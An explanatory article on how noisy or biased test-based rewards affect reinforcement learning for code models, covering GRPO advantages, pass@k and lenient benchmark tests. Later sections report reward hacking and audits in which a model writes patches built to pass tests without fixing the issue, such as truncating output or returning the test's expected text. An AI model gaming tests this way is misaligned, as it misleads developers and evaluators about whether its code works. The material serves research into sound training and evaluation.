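# Biased rewards in reinforcement learning for code generation, and what passing the tests then shows

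## How code generators are trained and graded with tests

Reinforcement learning for code generation trains a language model to write programs by trial and error. The model writes several programs for the same task, a computer scores each one, usually by running it against tests, and an update to the model makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, is a stand-in for whether the program works, which nobody can check directly at that scale, and it is sometimes wrong. A reward is biased when its errors follow a pattern, so that the same kind of task or program repeatedly gets the wrong score. Researchers also grade finished models with tests, so such a pattern can affect both what a model learns and how well it appears to have learned.

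### Functional correctness

A program's specification is a description of what it must do, such as a contest problem, the comment at the top of a function, or a bug report. The program is functionally correct if it meets its specification on every permitted input. A test suite is a finite set of inputs and checks, and it nearly always covers a tiny part of the permitted inputs.

Take the specification "return the largest number in a non-empty list of integers" and this attempt at it:

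```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and the suite has three tests: [3, 1, 2] must give 3, [4, 9] must give 9, and [7] must give 7. The function passes all three but wrongly returns 0 for [−5, −2], where the correct answer is −2. A fourth test with only negative numbers would expose the fault. One failure is enough to show that the function is wrong, because a correct function passes every test whose expected answer follows from the specification. Passing the whole suite doesn't prove the function correct, since it may still fail on an input that no test covers.

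The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously remarked that testing can reveal bugs but never prove there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception, which is that if a function has finitely many inputs, one can try them all. This seldom helps in practice. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

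Much of the literature uses the term more loosely. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, counts a program as functionally correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which are small tests of a single piece of code. By this measure, the function above is correct. This definition is reasonable because developers judge code this way themselves, and the older practice of comparing a program's text with a reference solution is unreliable, since programs with very different text can do the same job. The paper's benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

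### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, and each program sampled from it during training is called a rollout. For an agent (a model that uses tools such as a terminal), a rollout is a whole working session that ends in a program.

Each training step begins with a batch of tasks. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained for 768 steps, each with 64 programming problems and 16 sampled programs per problem, or 1,024 programs per step. The training software runs every program on the tests for its task. Under the simplest reward, which is binary, a program earns 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

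The reward alone does not settle how strongly the model should react. A pass means little on a task where every rollout passes and a good deal on a task where the other fifteen fail. Older methods handled this by training a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with a simple comparison inside the group of rollouts for the same task. The method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and it gives rollout i the advantage

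Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the rollout's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.0625, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The passing program gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing by the number of rollouts, as in the formula in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Dividing by one less than that number would give advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.

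If a fraction p of the group passes, each passing program gets an advantage of √((1 − p) / p). In a group of sixteen, that is +3.87 if only one program passes and +0.26 each if fifteen pass. A passing program therefore gets more weight when fewer others pass, even if it is incorrect.

The update then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token (a word or fragment of code) more likely if its program has a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. The change grows with the size of the advantage, but a clipping rule limits how much one update can change the probabilities. Every token in a program shares the same advantage, so a line that contains a bug gets the same credit as the lines around it.

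If all the rollouts in a group pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, as Wu and colleagues point out. Developers therefore look for tasks of moderate difficulty. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes excluding tasks on which all or nearly all rollouts in a group earn the same reward.

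### False positives and false negatives

The trainers intend a reward R\*, which is 1 for a functionally correct program and 0 for any other. The tests produce a reward R, which may differ from R\*. A false positive is a wrong program that passes the tests (R − R\* = +1), and a false negative is a correct program that fails them (R − R\* = −1). The Youden index, the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of wrong programs that pass, combines both kinds of error in one number.

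The rows below use the group of four to show the effect of each error. In every row, the tests give rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, and training uses advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58. The rows differ only in which programs are actually correct.

| Correct programs | Intended rewards | Advantages from the intended rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
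| The first and second | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

When no program is correct, an accurate reward would leave the model unchanged, but a single false positive makes the update favour a wrong program. When two programs are correct and the tests reject one of them, the rejected program gets −0.58 instead of +1, so the update makes a correct solution less likely. The Qwen Team's paper *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also reports that false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives penalize correct behaviour. The training algorithm receives only the four rewards, so it cannot tell these cases apart.

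### Pass@k

The usual score for a finished model is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Evaluators sample n programs for a task, where n is at least k, count the c programs that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain no passing one. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. With ten samples of which two pass, and k = 5, the fraction is 56 / 252 and pass@5 comes to 0.78.

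The obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.67 in the same case and is too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore used the estimator above, which is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true value. They drew 200 samples per problem. Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with 100.

"Unbiased" here refers only to sampling error. The estimator counts every program that passes the tests as correct, and a larger k gives wrong programs more chances to pass. If a model never solves a task, but 2 percent of its programs pass because of a gap in the tests, its pass@1 on that task is 2 percent and its pass@100 is about 87 percent.

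### Kinds of reward

A verifier is whatever assigns the reward, most commonly a test suite. A binary reward is given only if the program passes every test, while graded rewards give partial credit, for example based on the fraction of tests passed. Similarity rewards compare the program with a reference solution, a program already accepted as correct. Static checks examine the code without running it, as a compiler does. A judging model reads the program or tries it out, then scores it.

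Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers and recommend execution as the main reward wherever tests exist, supplemented by other signals. One reason systems depart from this is that running a large project's tests for every rollout takes a lot of compute. SWE-RL, a system for fixing reported bugs, replaced execution with a similarity score.

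In 2022, Le, Wang and colleagues introduced *CodeRL*, an early system for training a language model on test results. It treated each token as an action and issued a reward when the program was complete. The reward was +1 if the program passed every unit test, and one of three graded penalties if it did not. The training problems came from APPS, a collection of 10,000 coding problems with about 21 tests each. The trained model solved 2.69 percent of the APPS test problems at the first attempt.

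*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) says that pass/fail feedback can be noisy because some problems have few tests with incomplete coverage. Its developers trained a separate model on the pass/fail results and used that model's scores as the reward, which worked better on their in-house problems than the raw results did. DeepSeek then returned to rewards based on fixed rules, such as whether code passes its unit tests, and used them with GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), R1's success made such rewards prominent.

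### Tasks from pull requests

Exercises like HumanEval's take a few lines to solve, but professional programmers mostly change existing code in repositories, which hold a project's files and their history. On GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, a user reports a bug or requests a feature in an issue. A developer answers with a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Merged pull requests often include new tests. When one does, it and the issue provide all the parts of a task: the issue serves as the specification, the developer's changes as the reference solution, and the new tests as the core of a test suite.

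To build the *SWE-bench* benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed test files. They then ran the tests before and after applying each fix, and kept only the pull requests with at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning a test that failed on the old code and passed on the new. This left 2,294 tasks.

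The model receives the issue and the old code and must produce a patch, which is a list of edits. The patch counts as a solution if it applies to the code and all the tests for the task pass. These include fail-to-pass tests and pass-to-pass tests. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026) defines pass-to-pass tests as those that must pass both before and after the change, so they catch damage to existing behaviour. SWE-bench tasks have a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests. Fewer tests cover the new behaviour, and 60 percent of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test to check whether the patch resolves the issue.

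Some issues are too vague to act on, and some tests require details that the issue doesn't specify. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) outlines how human software engineers filtered out such cases to create SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench.

Coding tasks with tests were first used to grade models and soon used to train them as well. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) presents 2,438 training tasks from 11 Python repositories that SWE-bench does not use. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated the construction of such tasks and produced 807,693 of them, in many programming languages, from about 33 million pull requests. In their pipeline, a language model separates each pull request into a test patch and a fix patch. An agent then sets up the software and writes a script that runs the developers' tests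 or, where those are hard to run, new tests that the agent writes. The script must fail on the code without the fix and succeed on the code with it. The same language model drives the agent and inspects the script. It rejects any script that only searches the source text for expected phrases, because such a script could fail on one version and succeed on the other without running either.

This before-and-after check is the standard safeguard, and the Beam report also describes it. It runs the tests on only two programs, the faulty original and the developers' fix, so it does not show whether the tests will correctly grade a program that a model writes. The issue text may also omit requirements that the developers settled in conversation. In SWE-Universe, some tests that passed the check still do not match their task descriptions, which can cause both false positives and false negatives.

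Beam's developers added model-based reviews to look for both faults. Their stated aim was tasks with "zero noise in their rewards". They still had to remove tasks when training runs revealed new cases of reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing the task.

The test suites used for training and grading therefore have similar origins and similar gaps. Any program that passes the relevant suite is rewarded in training or counted as correct by the benchmark. If the reward consistently errs in one direction, it is unclear what a high score still shows.

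## Random error and bias in a reward

Some wrong rewards largely cancel out over a training run. Suppose the machine that runs the tests is overloaded, and 5% of programs time out and fail regardless of quality. A correct program that fails once will probably pass the next time the model writes it. The three tests for `largest` in the previous section have a different fault. None of them uses a list of negative numbers, so a program that starts its search from 0 passes every time the model writes it.

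Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the program is correct. The errors caused by the overloaded machine are random. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on the task or on a feature of the program, and a reward with systematic errors is biased. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the model can produce the feature that causes it often enough for training to reinforce that feature.

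Most test suites give the same program the same result every time, so their errors are mostly systematic. For this reason, Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object to experiments that flip rewards at random. Random errors are still worth considering first, because a short calculation is enough to work out their effect on training.

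### The gap between correct and wrong programs

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO. Take a single task, and let

- w be the share of the model's programs that are wrong,
- a be the share of correct programs that pass the tests,
- b be the share of wrong programs that pass.

The Youden index is J = a − b. It equals 1 for perfect tests and 0 for tests that pass correct and wrong programs equally often. It is negative if wrong programs pass more often than correct ones.

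The mean reward, q, is the share of all programs that pass:

q = (1 − w)a + wb = a − Jw

A reward that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has the standard deviation

σ = √(q(1 − q))

Correct programs earn a on average and wrong ones earn b, so their average advantages under GRPO are

correct programs: (a − q) / σ = Jw / σ

wrong programs: (b − q) / σ = −J(1 − w) / σ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a gap of J / σ. Since σ is positive, the sign of J determines which programs training favours. The formula uses the long-run mean and standard deviation, and those of a group of 8 or 16 rollouts scatter around them.

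Rad and colleagues then derived how the share of wrong programs changes during training. In the simplest case,

dw/dt = −η (J / σ) [w(1 − w)]²

The left side is the speed at which w changes, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The product w(1 − w) is largest when half the programs are wrong and zero when all or none are. The product appears twice, once because an update depends on comparing correct programs with wrong ones, and again because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes when the model's parameters change.

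If J is above zero, the right side is negative and wrong programs become rarer. If J is zero, the average update is zero, and the model changes only through random variation in sampling. If J is below zero, wrong programs become more common as training continues. The equation also predicts no change when w is exactly 1, because the model never writes a correct program that training could reinforce.

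Suppose a suite passes 95 percent of correct programs and 15 percent of wrong ones, and 60 percent of the rollouts are wrong. Then J is 0.80, q is 0.47 and σ is 0.499, so the gap is about 1.60. With perfect tests, q would be 0.40 and the gap about 2.04. At this point in training, the errors slow learning to about 79 percent of the speed it would have with perfect tests, but they don't change its direction.

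### The same error rate, concentrated

Now suppose the same 15 percent arises because the tests for 15 in every 100 tasks accept every wrong program. The tests for the other 85 accept none, and the tests for every task still reject 5 percent of correct programs.

| Tasks | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | J | Advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with errors spread evenly | 95% | 15% | 0.80 | 1.60 |
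| The 85 sound tasks | 95% | 0% | 0.95 | 1.96 |
| The 15 faulty tasks | 95% | 100% | −0.05 | −0.36 |

The average J over the 100 tasks is still 0.80, so it does not show that training now pushes the model away from correct programs on 15 of them. On those tasks, every incorrect program passes and some correct ones fail. In about 72 percent of groups of sixteen, all the programs pass and the model learns nothing. In the other 28 percent, the update makes at least one correct program less likely. If the faulty tests also accepted every correct program, J would be exactly 0 on these tasks, and training on them would only waste computing time.

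Errors can also concentrate on a feature of the program. Suppose that on a single task 15 percent of the wrong programs have a feature that always makes them pass the tests, and all other wrong programs fail. J is again 0.80, but programs with the feature have an average advantage of +1.06, compared with +0.96 for correct programs. The update therefore favours programs with the feature most, and J falls as they spread. Once half of the wrong programs have the feature, J is 0.45.

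Rad and colleagues assume that all wrong programs for a task have the same chance of passing, so their calculation excludes this case. A value of J measured before training therefore describes later training only if the errors are close to random.

### Random flips in code training

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction on Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 tasks, with eight rollouts per task and 1,410 updates. They treated the full test suite's result as the truth, then flipped it at random, independently for each program. They ran each setting five times and scored the runs without flips on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of these on the first attempt.

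| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training switched from improving the model to harming it where the formula predicts. The model improved even when the reward rejected 70 percent of its correct programs, and it lost nearly all its ability when J was slightly negative. The training software may have contributed to that loss by giving zero reward to answers that exceeded the length limit, even if the model was on the way to a correct program.

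At a J of 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their result for the end of training, where the share of wrong programs shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives and only 1/t if there are some. However, that result implies the opposite, that false positives do less harm than false negatives in the long run.

The gap formula explains this better. At equal J, false negatives alone leave a wider gap than false positives alone whenever more than half the programs are wrong. On a task where 12.8 percent of programs are correct, the gap is 1.56 with false negatives only and 0.68 with false positives only. This is because GRPO gives a pass more weight when fewer programs pass, and false negatives reduce the number of passes while false positives increase it. In groups of eight the difference is smaller, about 0.75 against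 0.60, because with false negatives only, 73 percent of groups contain no passing program. Once a model solves most of its tasks, the order reverses and false negatives become the more harmful error.

The paper's title refers to its claim that random errors change the rate of learning but not its fate, so a model trained with a noisy reward eventually reaches the same accuracy. The experiment could not confirm this because every run stopped after two passes through the data. The claim also depends on training without a KL penalty, a common addition that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that with the penalty, training settles where this pull balances the effect of the reward. A lower J weakens the reward's effect, so some of the loss in accuracy is permanent.

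### Flipping whole groups and single programs

J does not fully describe even random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared four ways of flipping test results at the same rate. They trained with 16 rollouts per problem on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. The reward was the fraction of tests a program passed, with a penalty of −0.25 for an answer with no code block. The table gives the best average reward on 90 other problems, scored without flips, when the flip rate in training was 10 percent.

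| What each flip changes | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no flips) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for every program in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every result of one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One result of one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

A flip rate of 10 percent gives a J of 0.80 for individual test results in all four cases. Flips that affect a whole group reduce performance by about 1 point or less, while flips within a group reduce it by 3 to 5 points. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

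The advantages explain much of the contrast. Flipping every result in a group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times the correct one. When f is 15 percent, this factor is 0.7, so training still moves in the right direction on average.

Flipping one program's result changes its reward relative to the others in its group. When all sixteen programs in a group are correct, an accurate reward is the same for each and causes no update. Flipping all sixteen results also leaves the rewards equal, but flipping just one gives that program an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26. If each result is flipped independently with a probability of 10 percent, about 81 percent of such groups contain at least one flipped result. Individual flips therefore cause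 updates from groups that should produce none, and these groups become more common as the model improves.

Plesner and colleagues studied whole-group flips most closely, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each flip rate. Rates of 5, 10 and 15 percent lowered the best score by between 0.6 and 1.2 points. The loss was about 2 points at 30 percent and 8 points at 40 percent. The statistical uncertainty is as large as the smaller effects. At 15 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.0.

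When 50 percent of the test results are flipped at random, they carry no information, yet the best score still averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. The penalty for a missing code block was never flipped, so it still taught the model to format its answers. Part of the improvement in every run may therefore come from better formatting.

These experiments chose at random whether to flip the reward each time a problem came up. Over 260 training steps, each problem came up about 33 times. At a flip rate of 15 percent, the reward was wrong about five of those times and right the other 28. If the same 15 percent of problems had wrong rewards every time, the model would get no correct rewards on those problems to offset the wrong ones. Plesner and colleagues did not test such persistent errors.

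Two further runs used verifiers whose errors were not random flips. In each run, a language model read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test, and these predictions served as the reward. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90 percent of the passing results, but the smaller one mistook more failures for passes. With one run per judge, the experiment cannot show which errors caused the decline.

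### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, trainers can adjust the update to compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Both methods assume that a program's chance of passing depends only on whether it is correct.

The backward correction replaces the reward r with an estimate of the true reward:

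(r − b) / (a − b)

In the running example, where a is 0.95 and b is 0.15, a pass counts as 1.0625 and a fail as −0.1875. Correct programs then average 0.95 × 1.0625 − 0.05 × 0.1875 = 1, and wrong programs average 0, as they would with perfect tests. The correction requires both error rates, and because it divides by J, it magnifies chance variation when J is small. For example, if a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, a pass counts as +5 and a fail as −5.

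The forward correction requires only the false-negative rate, 1 − a. It gives each passing program a weight of 1 − a and each failing program a weight of −a, which in the example are +0.05 and −0.95. Correct programs average 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0. Wrong programs average 0.15 × 0.05 − 0.85 × 0.95 = −0.80, which is −J. On average, the update lowers the probability of wrong programs and has no direct effect on correct ones, but correct programs gain the probability that wrong ones lose because the total must be 1. The false-positive rate isn't needed because it affects only the size of the update.

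Both corrections must replace GRPO's usual advantage. The backward correction only shifts and scales the rewards, so subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation would undo it completely.

Cai and colleagues tested the corrections on mathematics problems, where the usual verifier is a program that compares the final answer with an answer key. Such programs often reject correct answers written in an unexpected format. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, they sent a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model and counted how many it labeled correct. With this estimate, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models.

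They also tried errors that depended on the format of the answer. The verifier accepted 20 percent of wrong answers, and it rejected 5 percent of correct answers in some formats and 45 percent in others. Training without a correction reduced the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3 to 17.6 percent. Training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2 percent, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9 percent. The corrections can therefore work despite some systematic errors. Here J was 0.75 for the easier formats and 0.35 for the harder ones, so a correct answer was always more likely than a wrong one to earn the reward.

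Zhu and Kang created errors without that property. They took answers that seemed wrong from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's attempts at mathematics problems and used them as the answer key for training the same model. Some of these answers turned out to be right, so they removed 16.4 percent of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong keys. On these problems, a correct answer earned no reward, while the model's usual mistake earned the full reward. Training only on wrong keys gave an average reward 149 percent higher than training on correct keys, because the model already tended to produce the answers in the wrong keys. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard benchmark, was 9 points lower.

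When half the keys were wrong, the forward correction brought no consistent improvement over plain GRPO, even though Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. This is because it always gives a pass a weight 1 higher than a fail, whatever the false-negative rate. That is right for problems with a correct key, but it reinforces mistakes on problems where only a mistake can pass. The backward correction has the same limitation because it also gives a pass a higher value than a fail on every task. Both corrections use average error rates to adjust the size of the update, but neither can identify the tasks on which the update's direction is wrong.

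The same thing happened with human errors. Zhu and Kang corrected errors in 372 of 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset of questions to be translated into SQL database queries. The reward depended on whether a query returned the same result as the reference query. Across five models, training on the original tasks gave 5.7 to 12.1 percent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not reliably help, and it made the result worse on one model. Tests written by a language model could cause similar errors if that model makes the same mistake about the specification as the model being trained.

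### Evidence across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, published up to September 2026, and concluded that the kind of error affects training more than its frequency does. Random errors tend to slow learning. Exploitable false positives can stop learning or cause a collapse, even if rare at first, as Egashira and colleagues found in controlled arithmetic tasks. Systematic errors that the model cannot exploit reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect, as in a comparison of weak and strengthened tests on MBPP.

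Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier good enough in their title, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive in theirs. These claims seem to conflict because the two papers tested different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues mostly used random flips, while Zhu and Kang used errors that matched the model's own mistakes.

Real errors also seem to cluster by task. One study in the review found a correlation of 0.53 between a mathematics verifier's failures across eight rollouts for the same problem. Independent errors would give a correlation of about zero, although some of the measured correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problems.

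The error rate still matters within each kind of error, and the formula for random errors has exceptions. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4, a value at which the formula predicts only slower learning. In another, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The second experiment used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, and it left out the clipping rule that limits each update, which may account for part of the drop.

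The evidence comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters. Qwen models can respond unusually to bad rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Such a model may seem to tolerate errors in the reward partly because it has memorized the benchmark.

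Most of the studies trained models on mathematics, and several central results come from a single run or a single pair of model and judge. Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of the effects, because the studies differ too much in models and training budgets to compare effect sizes. They found no study of how verifier errors affect the training of agents, such as those that fix bugs in repositories. Their findings on such tasks come from audits of the tests.

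## Tests that accept wrong programs

A test suite is lenient if it leaves part of the specification unchecked, so that a program can get that part wrong and still pass. The three tests for `largest` are lenient, and the resulting errors are systematic. Gupta and Joshi found that test suites tend to err by accepting wrong programs, whereas checkers for mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers.

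Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, describe leniency with three sets of behaviour. In a well-formed task, each set lies inside the next:

tested behaviour ⊆ specified behaviour ⊆ behaviour of the reference solution

When a wrong program passes the tests, its fault is in behaviour that the specification covers but the tests do not. Comparing the program with a reference solution turns up harmless differences as well as faults, because the reference solution also does things that the specification leaves open. Suppose the specification for `largest` covers only non-empty lists. If the reference solution raises an error when the list is empty and another program returns nothing, the two behave differently, but neither is wrong.

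### Where the gaps lie

Some test suites lack the input that would expose a fault. One task in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose developers wrote its tasks and tests from scratch, requires changing a programming language's interpreter so that the statement a[::-1] = b writes the elements of b into a in reverse order. Yao and colleagues examined a patch that writes the elements into a one at a time. This works if a and b are different lists, as they are in all the official tests. But the patch handles a[::-1] = a incorrectly because it overwrites elements before reading them. If a is [1, 2, 3], the result is [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1].

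Tests can miss much more than one unusual input. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to add a cache, a store of recent results, to an existing program. The tests cover only what happens when something fails, so a cache that never saves or finds anything passes them all.

Other suites run the right inputs but check only part of the output. In another DeepSWE task, the program must save compressed snapshots, and the tests compare only their length. One patch passed this check by cutting the compressed data short, leaving a file that no program could decompress.

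A suite may also test the wrong changes. Developers often put several changes into one pull request, and the tests may cover only those that the issue does not mention. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found two such tasks in a public training set. On both, a patch that did not address the issue earned the full reward.

Finally, a benchmark may run only some of the tests that exist. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran every test file on 877 passing patches from three coding agents. On average, 7.8 percent of each agent's patches failed. One failing patch changed how Django, a Python web framework, encodes user session data, and Django's existing decoder could not read the result.

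### Eighty times as many tests

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) measured how much missing test inputs had raised scores on HumanEval. For each task, ChatGPT read the reference solution and some existing tests and proposed about 30 new inputs. A program then made small random changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it had about 1,000 more. For 83 of the 164 tasks, the researchers wrote conditions to filter out inputs the specification does not permit.

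The reference solution supplied the expected answer for each new input, so it needed to be correct. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions and rewrote all of them, including those without faults. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6, by their count, to 764.

One task asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in ascending order and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorts the common elements and then converts them to a set, a Python data type that does not preserve order. The original tests accepted the program because the elements happened to come out in ascending order for the lists they used. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the program returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

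The table shows the percentage of tasks that four models solved with one program per task.

| Model | Original tests | With the added tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |

Phind-CodeLlama scored below ChatGPT on the original tests but above it on the new ones, because fewer of its programs that passed the original tests were wrong. Across 26 models, the new tests lowered pass@1 by up to 19.3 percent of its original value and pass@100 by up to 28.9 percent.

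The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues selected small subsets of the new suite by different rules and scored GPT-4 on each. GPT-4 scored 86.0 on about 11 tests per task chosen to run every branch of the reference solution, so these tests missed most of the wrong programs. It scored 82.9 on a similar number chosen to detect small bugs planted in the reference solution. On about 14 tests chosen because they had caught wrong programs written by other models, it scored 78.7, close to its 76.2 on the full suite. Tests that run all of the reference code can therefore still miss the mistakes that models make.

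### Reviews by engineers

Tests for repository tasks can also accept wrong programs, even after people have checked the tasks. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write extra tests and found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that 93 engineers had screened.

SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, was meant to be a harder successor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes a review in which an automatic filter picked out 286 suspect tasks and five software engineers examined each one. For 9.4 percent of the 731 tasks, the fault the engineers chose most often was low coverage, meaning that an incomplete fix could pass. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, gave 4.1 percent. The engineers were more likely to see several faults in the same task, which may explain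 some of the difference.

A reviewer who finds a gap in the tests still has to think of a wrong program that would pass them. Another approach is to ask a model to write one.

### Attacking the tests

The November 2026 version of Rajan's audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the attacking model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote up to three patches intended to pass the tests while changing what the program does. The software applied each patch to the project and ran the official tests. If the patches failed, the software gave the model the test output and let it try again, for up to three rounds.

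A patch that passes is not yet evidence of a gap, because the attacker sometimes writes a correct fix. One Django task illustrates the problem. A web response should be able to carry binary data from a database. All three of the attacker's patches passed:

- The first returns the text from the test, whatever data it receives.
- The second decodes the data as text and encodes it again. This works in the test but crashes on binary data that is not valid text, which is the case in the issue.
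- The third uses a different function from the developers' fix, with identical results. It is correct.

Rajan therefore compared every passing patch with the reference fix in two stages. The first compared the text of the changes and removed exact copies. In the second, a language model wrote inputs, and the software ran both versions of the program on them and compared their behavior. Of the 25 passing patches, five were copies, two behaved identically to the reference fix, and the other 18 behaved differently. On three tasks, only the correct fix had passed. Removing these tasks lowered the count from 14 to 11, or 22.4 percent. The first version of the audit omitted the comparison and reported 28.6 percent, also printed as 28.5. Later papers, including the survey by Gupta and Joshi, still cite the older figure.

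The same comparison with a stronger attacker gave very different rates.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the reference fix |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown 30 lines of the reference fix | 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% |

Every row used the same tests, but a better model or a larger budget raises the rate, so these rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests. An attacker can expose a gap only on a task where at least one of its patches passes the tests. In one run, Sonnet 5.5, which could see the fix, passed the tests on 32 tasks, and on 28 of them at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference. Over three runs, it found such a patch on 35 tasks, or 71 percent.

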